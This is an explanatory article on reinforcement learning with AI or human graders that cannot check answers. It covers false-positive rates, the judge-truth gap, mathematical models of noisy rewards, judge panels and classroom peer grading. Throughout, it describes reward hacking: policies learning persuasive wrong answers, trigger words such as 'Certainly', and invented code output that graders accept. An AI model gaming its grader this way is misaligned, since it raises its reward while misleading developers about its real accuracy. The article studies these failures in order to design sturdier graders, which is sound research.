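# Rewarding correct reasoning with graders that cannot check it

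## The problem of grading without an answer key

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve an AI language model after its initial training on text. The model answers questions, a grader scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a question has a known solution, a short program can do the grading. But many tasks people want these models to do, such as writing a new proof or explaining why a company's sales fell, have no known solution. A person or a second AI model then reads the answer and judges whether it is right, and the first model learns from that judgment even if it is wrong.

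A grader without the answer key can accept a wrong solution even to a school arithmetic problem. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and used a model with 7 billion as its grader. One problem asked how many pictures three people draw altogether if Randy draws 5, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. At training step 57, the smaller model correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The larger model received the question and the solution but not the reference answer, and it gave the solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, high enough to be accepted.

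That solution is short and orderly, every line except the last is true, and nothing in it looks like a trick. A persuasive error is a wrong answer that a grader is likely to accept, and a training procedure that rewards such errors will produce more of them.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The policy is the model being trained. The grader is the person or system that scores its answers, and an AI grader is usually called a judge.

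Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common way to train a policy on scores. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, 8 in Wang's experiments, and the grader scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from every score, usually divides by the spread of the scores, and makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the grader gives 1 to three of the eight answers and 0 to the other five. The average is 0.375, so before the division each accepted answer gets +0.625 and each rejected one gets −0.375. If one of the three accepted answers contains a wrong sum, it gets the same +0.625 as the two correct ones. If all eight answers receive the same score, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

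Scores between 0 and 1 create another problem because they rank wrong answers against each other. Wang shows two solutions to a question about city populations that a smaller policy wrote before it was trained against a judge. The correct answer is 12,000. The policy answered 7,000 and 14,500, and the judge scored these 0.15 and 0.32. If those two solutions had formed a group, GRPO would have reinforced the second one.

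Some training set-ups use a verifiable reward, which comes from comparing the answer with a known one, running tests, or checking a formal proof. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek had the model it was training put each mathematical answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could match it, and ran the model's programs against prepared tests. DeepSeek did not use learned graders in this part of the training because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Programs that compare answers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of a text-matching checker that may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

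A judge with a reference can accept more variation in an answer's form. It receives the question, the known answer and the policy's answer, and returns a verdict, which *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes as v = LLM(q, r, c). It needs little knowledge of the subject if it follows the reference.

Removing r from the formula gives a reference-free judge, which receives the question and the answer but no answer key. Wang's judge was of this type, and its instructions ended with "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The same kind of model can judge with or without a reference. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compared rewards from an AI judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 with a reference and without one. Removing the reference changes the judge's task from comparing two answers to determining whether one answer is correct.

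### Measuring a grader

Two rates describe a grader that accepts or rejects answers. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The grader's discrimination, J, is the TPR minus the FPR. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader no better than chance has a J of 0.

J matters for training because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.4. The subtraction removes the 0.4 they share, so the policy can learn only from the difference of 0.5, which is J. As Gupta and Joshi point out, this requires the grader's errors to depend only on whether the answer is correct, which is a strong assumption.

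A judge that returns a score also needs a threshold for accepting an answer. Wang set that threshold before training, at the score where the judge accepted 80% of the correct answers. At that threshold, the judge from the pictures problem also accepted 22% of its policy's wrong answers at the start of training, for a J of 0.58, so the wrong sum was not a rare exception.

How much to trust an acceptance also depends on how often the policy is right. Similarly, a positive result on a medical screening test is weaker evidence of disease when the disease is rare. The table shows one grader, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4, grading 1,000 answers from each of five policies.

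| Policy's accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct | Judge-truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 380 | 425 | 11% | +37.5 points |
| 20% | 180 | 320 | 500 | 36% | +30 points |
| 50% | 450 | 200 | 650 | 69% | +15 points |
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 800 | 90% | 0 |
| 95% | 855 | 20 | 875 | 98% | −7.5 points |

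The grader is the same in every row, but its approval is good evidence of a correct answer near the bottom of the table and poor evidence near the top. This is a problem because the policies in the top rows have the most room to improve, whereas one that already gets 95% of its answers right has little.

The last column gives the judge-truth gap, the share of answers the grader accepts minus the share that are correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, breaks it into two parts:

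gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR)

The first part counts wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. The two can cancel, so a small gap does not by itself mean the grader is good. In the 80% row, the gap is zero even though the grader accepts 80 wrong answers and rejects 80 correct ones. A large positive gap is less ambiguous. The gap is largest when the grader accepts every answer, and it then equals the share of answers that are wrong.

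The numbers in the table are plausible. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, write programs for recent coding problems and then judge them without running them. About 30% of the programs worked, and the model accepted 44.5% of those that didn't. The resulting gap was 27.5 points, so roughly half of the programs the model approved were broken.

A grader is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its verdict is right. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) requires that about 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 be correct, and that this stay true as the policy changes. A single wrong answer at 0.82 therefore doesn't show that the grader is miscalibrated, because about 18 in every 100 such answers should be wrong. But Wang had fitted the judge's scale to answers from untrained policies, and by step 57 the policy was writing different ones.

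The table shows why the second half of the requirement is so hard to meet. Acceptance by the same grader should carry a confidence of 0.36 for one policy and 0.90 for another, but the grader cannot determine the policy's accuracy from a single answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw a version of this on problems that their starting model mostly failed, where their judge's average score was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct.

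Calibration alone is not enough either. A grader that gave every answer the same score, equal to the policy's average accuracy, would be perfectly calibrated. But GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, so identical scores would provide no training signal.

### Graders that cannot check and graders that do not

Two graders may have the same false-positive rate for different reasons. One is that the grader cannot solve the problems itself. Qwen3-1.7B solved less than a third of the coding problems it was judging, so in most cases it had no correct solution to compare with a broken program. Asking it to take more care will not give it the knowledge it lacks.

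Qwen3-4B, a larger model in the same family, solved 93% of school arithmetic problems in Zhou's tests when it worked on them alone. When shown a policy's wrong answers to such problems, it still accepted 65% of them, even before any training had taught the policy what the judge would accept. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, a grader's tendency to adopt the answer it has been shown instead of working out its own. Commit-first grading is meant to counter anchoring by making the grader write down its own answer before comparing it with the submitted one. In Zhou's tests, this step helped judges that could solve the problems but made Qwen3-1.7B slightly worse on code, so whether to use it depends on which kind of failure a grader has.

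The wrong sum about the pictures is probably a case where the judge could have checked but did not. A model of that size should be able to add 5, 8 and 28, though Wang did not record how many of the problems the judge could solve. The judge also had to reply with a single word, which left it no space to redo the addition. When a judge fails to check something it could have checked, the reason is sometimes the set-up more than the model.

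More hopefully, a grader may be able to check an answer that it could never have found. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a moment. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the more familiar example of Sudoku, where solving the puzzle means trying many candidates but checking a finished grid is trivial.

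Computer scientists study the general difference between checking an answer and finding one as the P versus NP question. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that anyone who can check answers can in principle also find them by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the advantage of checking is that it avoids this search. Whether a clever method can always avoid the search when finding an answer is an open question. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects language models with a parallel in psychology, the difference between recalling a name and recognizing it.

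This evidence that reference-free grading is safe carries over only in part to ordinary questions. A grader can check a sudoku solution from the grid alone, but a grader who doesn't know the date of a treaty can judge only whether the claim that it dates from 1648 sounds right. *The Future of Facts* mentions an earlier test on factual questions in which the model Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers than at giving them, though the paper attributes this to the model already knowing those facts well.

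Studies that directly compare checking and solving in language models have conflicting results. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models grade their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems step by step, and used human annotations to determine which steps were correct. The share of steps that a model graded correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. This is encouraging, but it takes little skill to achieve. A model that approved every one of its own steps would score exactly as well at grading as at solving, and one that rejected every step would score better at grading whenever more than half of the steps were wrong. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice reasoning and program writing. Both findings can be true. A model that seldom solves a problem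 can easily score higher at grading by spotting some of the errors, but seeing a plausible wrong answer can only mislead a model that nearly always solves the problem, as Qwen3-4B does with school arithmetic.

Whether a grader is a non-expert depends on the task. Qwen3-4B is nearly an expert on school arithmetic, but even the strongest model is a non-expert on problems beyond its ability. Developers face this difficulty whenever they assess a new model that may be better than every available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction for the judge's biases can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

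### Why agreement with experts does not settle the matter

The usual way to vet a grader is to collect some answers, have experts mark them, and count how often the grader agrees. High agreement is evidence that the grader marks those answers well, but much weaker evidence that it is safe to train against.

If 95% of the test answers are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but has a J of zero. Reporting TPR and FPR separately fixes this, but not the harder problem that the policy changes during training while the test answers stay the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones, so its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83 with no change in the judge.

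The kind of answer a grader gets wrong also matters. Suppose one grader wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers at random, and another wrongly accepts 2% because it passes anything that opens with a certain phrase. Comparing them with expert graders would show the same false positive rate for both. A policy can't learn to exploit the random errors, but it can learn to open every answer with the phrase, which would raise the second grader's false positive rate above 2%. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a grader's errors matters more for training than their rate.

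Wrong rejections can also do unnoticed harm. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue (2026) trained models to either answer factual questions or decline. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the policy learned to decline 98% of new questions about such capitals. Its overall accuracy did not reveal this loss. Those eleven verdicts would hardly change an agreement score averaged over a whole set of questions.

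## Mathematical models of learning from an unreliable grader

An agreement score describes a grader at one moment, but training runs for thousands of updates, each of which changes the answers the grader scores next. Mathematical models of this process reach conclusions that seem to conflict. In one model, any grader that beats chance eventually leads the policy to correct answers. In another, accuracy can fall even though the grader accepts every correct answer. The models make different assumptions about the grader's mistakes.

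### Training when the error rates stay fixed

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide a policy's answers to one question into correct and wrong ones. Let p be the share that are wrong. The grader accepts each correct answer with probability TPR and each wrong one with probability FPR, whatever else the answer contains. The average reward is then

q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − J × p

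GRPO subtracts this average from every reward and divides by the standard deviation, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is σ = √(q × (1 − q)). The average score is then J × p / σ for a correct answer and −J × (1 − p) / σ for a wrong one. Suppose a policy is wrong 80% of the time (p = 0.8) and the grader has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4. The grader accepts half of all answers, so σ is 0.5, and the average scores are +0.8 for a correct answer and −0.2 for a wrong one. The difference between the two scores is always J / σ, which is 1 here.

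The policy can respond to that difference only if it produces both kinds of answer. An update moves the log-odds of a wrong answer by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p) × J / σ, and converting a change in log-odds into a change in p multiplies it by p × (1 − p) again. The result is

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. As long as the policy gives both correct and wrong answers, everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero. If J is negative, it grows toward one. If J is exactly zero, correct and wrong answers earn the same average score, and p only drifts at random because each group of answers is a small sample. Rad and colleagues call this switch a phase transition.

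According to the equation, a better grader changes only the speed of learning. With a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader, but it reaches the same result. The slowdown can be worse late in training, when the share of wrong answers falls as 1/t² with a perfect grader but only as 1/t if the grader sometimes rejects correct answers.

Rad and colleagues tested the boundary by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran each program the model wrote against tests, then flipped some of the results at random to produce a chosen TPR and FPR. They did five runs of 1,410 steps at each setting. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems before training, and the table shows how many it solved afterward.

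| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. It is less certain that noise doesn't affect the final result, because the runs ended with accuracies still far apart, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether the noisy runs would have caught up. The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than a J so close to zero would suggest. Rad and colleagues think the failing policy may have written longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero, pushing J down further.

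Of the two graders with a J of 0.3, the policy learned less from the one that accepted 70% of wrong answers than from the one that rejected 70% of correct answers. The spread σ explains this difference better than the late-stage rates, which Rad and colleagues link it to. When most answers are wrong, a grader that rarely accepts anything has a small σ, so J / σ is larger and early learning is faster. The late-stage rates favor the grader that never rejects a correct answer, but that grader did worse.

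The equation also omits the KL penalty, a common part of training that discourages the model from moving far from where it started. Rad and colleagues switched it off in their experiment, but they show that with the penalty, p settles at a value that depends on J, so a noisier grader does lower the final accuracy.

The steps must also be small, and the policy must already give some correct answers, because if p is 1, the right-hand side is zero and even a perfect grader has nothing to reinforce. The most important assumption is that mistakes are random and their rates fixed. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments that tested how far this holds, using random flips. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test with wrong rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower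 learning. A positive J therefore does not guarantee success, even when the errors are random.

### What a growing gap reveals

The judge-truth gap gives a way to notice when the error rates are not fixed. In terms of J, Zhou's formula for the gap becomes

gap = FPR − accuracy × (1 − J)

If TPR and FPR are fixed and J is positive, training raises accuracy, so the gap must shrink. If J started out positive and the gap grows during training, the error rates must have changed, usually because the policy has started to make different mistakes.

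Zhou also presents as falsifiable the claim that the gap between the grader's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy is at most 1 − accuracy. This is true by arithmetic, because a grader can at most accept every answer. Zhou's version with the policy's starting accuracy could fail, but only if training made the policy less accurate. How close training comes to the limit is more informative. In one of Zhou's runs, the gap reached 0.735 out of a possible 0.791.

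### How a grader with a positive J can fail

The FPR is an average over all the wrong answers a policy currently gives, and some of those may be far more convincing than others. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect. A policy starts with three types of answer:

- Correct answers make up 20%, and the grader accepts 95% of them.
- Ordinary errors make up 78%, and the grader accepts 40% of them.
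- Persuasive errors make up 2%, and the grader accepts 98% of them.

The FPR is about 0.41, so J is 0.54, and by that measure the grader is fairly good. Suppose training multiplies each type's share by exp(acceptance × t), where t is training time in arbitrary units, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| t | Correct | Ordinary errors | Persuasive errors | All answers accepted | J | Judge-truth gap |
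|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 52% | 0.54 | 32 points |
| 5 | 73% | 18% | 9% | 85% | 0.37 | 12 points |
| 10 | 87% | 1% | 12% | 95% | 0.03 | 8 points |
| 77 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 97% | −0.03 | 47 points |
| 150 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 98% | −0.03 | 88 points |

Training initially appears successful because it mostly replaces ordinary errors with correct answers. However, those ordinary errors kept the FPR low. Once they are nearly gone, almost every remaining error is persuasive, and J turns negative at about t = 11. Accuracy peaks at 87% at that point and then declines for the rest of training, while the share of answers the grader accepts rises throughout.

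This resolves the apparent conflict with the phase transition. Accuracy in the example rises while J is positive and falls once J is negative, as Rad and colleagues predict for each moment. The assumption that J keeps its starting value fails here. They acknowledge that the rates may drift in practice but tested only fixed rates.

No one could have predicted this decline from the starting J. If the grader accepted 94% of the persuasive errors instead of 98%, J would still be 0.54, but those errors would die out and accuracy would approach 100%. At exactly 95%, the ratio of persuasive errors to correct answers would stay constant, and accuracy would level off at 91%. The long-run outcome depends on whether the grader accepts the most persuasive errors even slightly more often than correct answers. Starting with fewer persuasive errors only delays the decline. With a tenth as many, accuracy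 would fall to half at about t = 154 instead of t = 77.

The exponential rule is a simplification. Rad and colleagues derive it for training that limits how far the policy moves in each update. Plain GRPO also reinforces common types of answer more strongly, so a rare persuasive error would take longer to spread.

A similar rise and fall can happen without any training. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score from the grader, so a larger n selects more strongly for a high score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) shows that for a broad class of such methods, the true quality of the selected answer inevitably rises and then falls as this selection gets stronger.

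### Random and exploitable errors

A grader's mistakes are dangerous if the policy can learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, among equally correct answers, its probability does not depend on the question or the answer, and systematic if it depends on some property of either, such as a keyword. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false acceptance exploitable if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

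Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, using an exact checker to which they added errors. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. They then made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", one model learned to open with it but still did mostly correct arithmetic, so its accuracy stalled at 64%, against 86% with a clean checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

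The damage depended mostly on how often the trigger appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Among triggers that went with bad answers, common ones caused collapse and rare ones faded away. The fading is only limited reassurance, because this checker accepted every correct answer, so no trigger could earn more than a correct answer. In the three-type example, persuasive errors do earn more than correct answers, which is why they win from a starting share of only 2%. Common triggers in the experiment had a different advantage, because the same habit earned a reward on every question, while a correct answer had to be worked out each time.

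A lower error rate did not always help either. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the true value on either side. Accepting wrong answers on only one side cut the starting FPR but led to worse results, especially for one of the two models, probably because the policy learned to shift its answers to that side. Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither J nor an overall error rate predicts how training will end.

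Wrong rejections were much less harmful, because a policy can learn to avoid them and still be rewarded for correct answers. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved.

Persuasive errors can spread even when the grader accepts them no more often than correct answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a fixed grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, so its J can never be negative. If the grader accepts a share a of all answers, and a share h of the accepted answers is wrong, accuracy is a × (1 − h). Suppose a rises from 60% to 70% while h rises from 50% to 60%. The reward improves, but accuracy drops from 30% to 28%.

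Moya and colleagues find two forces that can raise h. First, training reinforces accepted errors in proportion to how common they already are. Second, a model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones may favor accepted errors even more. This second force can also make accepted errors rarer. In their simulations, accuracy improved when 10% of the accepted answers were initially wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when half were.

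They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. By the end of training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They designed the experiment to make this outcome easy to reach. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final digits and a wrong beginning, and the model had already practiced copying such hints. The result therefore shows how far accuracy can fall when J is never negative, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

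The records of a training run may not reveal whether the grader accepted wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove that the questions, answers and verdicts would look the same either way. Detecting such errors requires outside information about correctness, such as an answer key that the grader never sees. Their proofs cover plain gradient ascent, while the language model experiment used GRPO. Gupta and Joshi still list a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO-style training as an open problem.

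Real checkers often fall between the two extremes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random flips are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which repeat the same mistake on the same answer. A policy may still fail to exploit such mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three model families against programming tests that let some wrong programs through. In 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed, every program that passed was wrong, so only wrong programs were reinforced. These errors did not become more common over 800 steps. In the largest persistent class of errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, which suggests that the policy had not settled on one exploit.

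### A judge that works out its own answer

Zhou derives a limit on the FPR of a judge that doesn't rely on how convincing an answer looks. The judge writes down its own final answer, uninfluenced by the submitted one, and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own solving accuracy

A judge that solves 93% of the problems would accept at most 7% of wrong answers, however persuasive they were. The actual rate is often much lower, because an arithmetic problem has many possible wrong answers and two solvers rarely give the same one. But on a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers match, so the false positive rate equals the judge's error rate.

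The accuracy in this formula is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong, which are likely to be the harder ones. Suppose the policy fails 20% of all problems, and the judge fails 7%, all of which the policy also fails. The judge then solves only 65% of the problems that the policy got wrong, and the limit rises from 7% to 35%. The limit may rise further during training, because the judge may be unable to solve a growing share of the problems that the policy still gets wrong. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection.

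The limit also gives a test for anchoring. If the FPR is above the limit, the submitted answer must have influenced the judge. One of Zhou's judges had instructions to recompute the solution but still accepted 72% of wrong answers, compared with its limit of 7%.

Even with a fully independent judge, the policy gets the most reward by giving the answer the judge gives most often. When that answer is wrong, training rewards the policy for copying the error. Commit-first grading can therefore protect a policy from learning to persuade, but it cannot reliably teach the policy to solve problems that the judge gets wrong.

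### Pooling several judges

Another defense is to ask several judges and accept an answer only if enough of them approve. This works well if their mistakes are independent. Zhou considers judges that are each more likely to accept an answer when a shared cue, such as how plausible the answer looks, is stronger. Apart from this cue, their verdicts are independent. If every judge is nearly certain to accept the most plausible errors, the panel is too. This holds for a unanimous vote, a majority vote, or any other rule under which an extra approval never hurts an answer's chances.

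In the three-type example, suppose an answer is accepted only if three judges with the same acceptance rates all accept it. The panel accepts only 6% of ordinary errors, which raises the initial J from 0.54 to 0.77. But it accepts 94% of persuasive errors and 86% of correct answers, so the gap between them grows from 3 points to 8. Under the same growth rule, accuracy would therefore fall to half by about t = 27 instead of t = 77, despite the higher J. A majority vote would delay that point to about t = 380, because it accepts over 99% of both correct answers and persuasive errors. Neither voting rule removes the persuasive errors.

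In practice, judges share many of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared AI judges' choices of the better of two responses with trusted labels. Among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average correlation between errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

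For n judges with an average error correlation of r, the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges, and that no way of weighting their votes could raise that number to three.

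These correlations do not prove that the judges respond to a single cue, because differences in question difficulty would also make their errors coincide. When Hossain and colleagues used the smaller models' results to adjust for difficulty, the correlation among leading models hardly changed on one dataset and fell slightly on another. They did not identify what caused the correlation. Because the correlations are well below 1, pooling still removes many errors that the judges don't share. Combining strong judges with weaker ones made the panel's errors more independent.

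Zhou's result does not apply if one judge reliably rejects the persuasive errors. Suppose a fourth judge in the example accepts 95% of correct answers but only 10% of persuasive errors. A panel that requires unanimity would then accept 81% of correct answers and 9% of persuasive errors, and training would eliminate those errors.

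## Studies of peer grading in classrooms

Students who grade the same work tend to make the same mistakes, as AI judges on a panel do. Teachers often have students grade each other, usually because a class is too large for staff to mark everything, and researchers have compared the students' grades with teachers' marks. The students are non-experts because they are still learning the subject, and the teacher's mark provides an outside check on correctness that a training run may lack.

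### Agreement with teachers

Falchikov and Goldfinch (2000) pooled 48 studies comparing students' marks with teachers' marks and found an average correlation of 0.69. Li and colleagues (2016), in *Peer assessment in the digital age*, found 0.63, and Sanchez and colleagues (2017) found 0.68. Squaring these correlations shows that one set of marks accounts for between 40% and 48% of the variation in the other.

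That is respectable for graders who haven't mastered the material. But a correlation ignores any constant difference, so the students' grades would correlate perfectly with the teacher's even if every one were 10 points too high. Such a difference wouldn't affect training with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. More seriously, a correlation, like an agreement score, can be high even when graders accept a particular error every time.

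If 60 of 100 hypothetical answers are correct, 34 contain obvious errors, and 6 contain the same subtle error, a grader who accepts the 60 and the 6 and rejects the rest has a correlation of 0.88 with the truth. That is far better than the average student grader, yet this grader misses the subtle error every time. Orsmond and colleagues (1996) found a real case in which similar total marks hid disagreement. According to Sealey's account in *Peer Assessing in Higher Education* (2013), students and tutors gave similar overall scores but agreed on only 18% of the marks for individual criteria. The students marked too high in 56% of cases and too low in 26%.

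Falchikov and Goldfinch found that students' marks were closer to teachers' marks when students gave one overall judgment based on criteria they understood well than when they marked several dimensions separately. Li and colleagues found better agreement when graders wrote comments as well as scores and helped to develop the criteria. Both findings come from comparing different studies, so neither establishes what causes the better agreement.

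### A course with thousands of graders

In 2012 Stanford ran a free online course on designing user interfaces through Coursera, with students grading each other's projects. *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* (Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues, 2013) describes the course's first two runs, in which 5,876 students graded. At least four random classmates graded each submission, and the median of their grades counted. Staff also graded 99 submissions. Every student was unknowingly given one of these to grade per assignment, so the 99 submissions received a median of 160 student grades each. Kulkarni and colleagues then drew five of a submission's student grades at random, compared their median with the staff grade, and repeated this 1,000 times.

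Peer grades had a correlation of 0.73 with staff grades. In the second run, 42.9% of the simulated grades were within 5 percentage points of the staff grade and 65.5% were within 10, so about a third were off by more than 10 points. Kulkarni and colleagues report an average absolute difference of 3%, but that figure must let grades that were too high offset grades that were too low, because the errors of more than 10 points would alone raise the average absolute difference above 3 points.

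Some of the disagreement came from the staff. When three staff members each graded the same 50 submissions in a later run, all three grades were within 10 points of the final grade for only 42% of the submissions. The projects were open-ended, and staff differed over what the assignments required.

The grades were accurate enough for the course's purpose. Students needed an average of 80% to earn a certificate, and over five assignments, grades that were too high partly offset grades that were too low. Kulkarni and colleagues estimate that grading errors affected about 6% of students.

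These students also had a lot of help. A rubric described poor and excellent work on each dimension. Before grading classmates, students practiced on up to five submissions that staff had already graded, and could compare their grades with the staff's grade and explanation. The 708 students in *Validity and Reliability of Scaffolded Peer Assessment of Writing* (Cho, Schunn and Wilson, 2006) also had guidance, carefully constructed rubrics and an incentive to take the task seriously. By contrast, a reference-free judge usually gets no worked examples from an expert. Peer grading in large online courses does not always go this well. Admiraal, Huisman and van de Ven examined three such courses in *Self- and Peer Assessment in Massive Open Online Courses* and rated the general quality of peer assessments as low to moderate.

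### Estimating each grader's bias

Some students are generous graders and others are harsh. Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, tried to correct for this with 63,199 grades from the same two runs of the Stanford course. Their basic model is

grade = true score of the submission + bias of the grader + random error

A grader's bias is how many points too high or too low she tends to mark. Her reliability is the inverse of the variance of her random errors, so a reliable grader's scores are close to the true score once we subtract her bias.

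Estimating a grader's bias requires the true scores of the work she graded, and estimating those scores requires the biases of everyone who graded that work. Piech and colleagues therefore start with provisional values and update them repeatedly. In each round, they draw new scores given the current biases and reliabilities, then draw new biases and reliabilities given those scores. They run 800 rounds, discard the first 80, and average the rest.

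Each estimate is cautious because it rests on so few grades. With the scores and reliability held fixed, the model's estimate of a bias is

d × n / (n + k)

where n is the number of submissions the person graded, d is how far her grades exceed the estimated scores on average, and k is the variance of her random errors divided by the variance of biases among graders. If five grades average 8 points too high and k is 1, the estimated bias is 6.7 points, because part of the excess is probably chance. The score estimates then subtract each grader's bias and give reliable graders more weight.

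Compared with taking the median of four grades, the full method cut the root-mean-square error from 7.95 points to 5.30 on the first run of the course and from 6.43 to 4.73 on the second. Correcting for bias alone achieved 95% of the improvement. Estimating reliability added little, because about five grades are too few to learn much about a grader's consistency. In simulated data, it made a notable difference only when students graded more than ten submissions each. The full method's gain may not carry over to other courses. In *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015), machine-learning methods did not improve on simple baselines.

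Piech and colleagues took the true grade of a submission to be the average grade given by all the students who graded it, not the staff grade, because they believed that disagreements between the two mostly came from ambiguities in the rubric. This choice greatly affects the measured error. The table shows how many grades fell within 10 points of the "truth" in the same two runs.

| Method and yardstick | First run | Second run |
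|---|---|---|
| Median of five students, against the staff grade (Kulkarni and colleagues) | 56.9% | 65.5% |
| Median of four students, against the average of all student graders (Piech and colleagues) | 81% | 88% |
| Full correction, against the average of all student graders (Piech and colleagues) | 95% | 97% |

The success rate rises by more than 20 points between the first two rows, although the method hardly changes. Part of the rise comes from noise in the staff grades, since a single staff member is a less stable reference than 160 students. The rest comes from disagreement between the students as a group and the staff, which correcting individual graders cannot remove. If one adds 10 points to every true score and subtracts 10 from every bias, the model predicts exactly the same grades. The model resolves this ambiguity by assuming that biases average zero, so any error that all graders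 share ends up in the estimated score.

### What more graders can and cannot remove

Averaging runs into the same limit. If graders share an error of c points on a submission and also make independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of the average of n grades is

c² + σ² / n

Adding graders shrinks only the second term. With c at 6 and σ at 12, the typical error is 8.5 points with four graders and 6.1 with a hundred, and it never drops below 6.

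In Kulkarni and colleagues' results, adding graders helped less as the panel grew. The share of grades within 10 points of the staff grade was 41% with one student grader, 60% with five and 64% with eleven. With 101 graders it would have been about 68%, so nearly a third of the grades would still have been more than 10 points off. Noise in the staff grades again explains some of this. But the students also had at least one bias that groups of them shared. They gave work from their own country 3.6% more on average, although they couldn't see who had made it, and enlarging a panel drawn from one country would not remove that bias.

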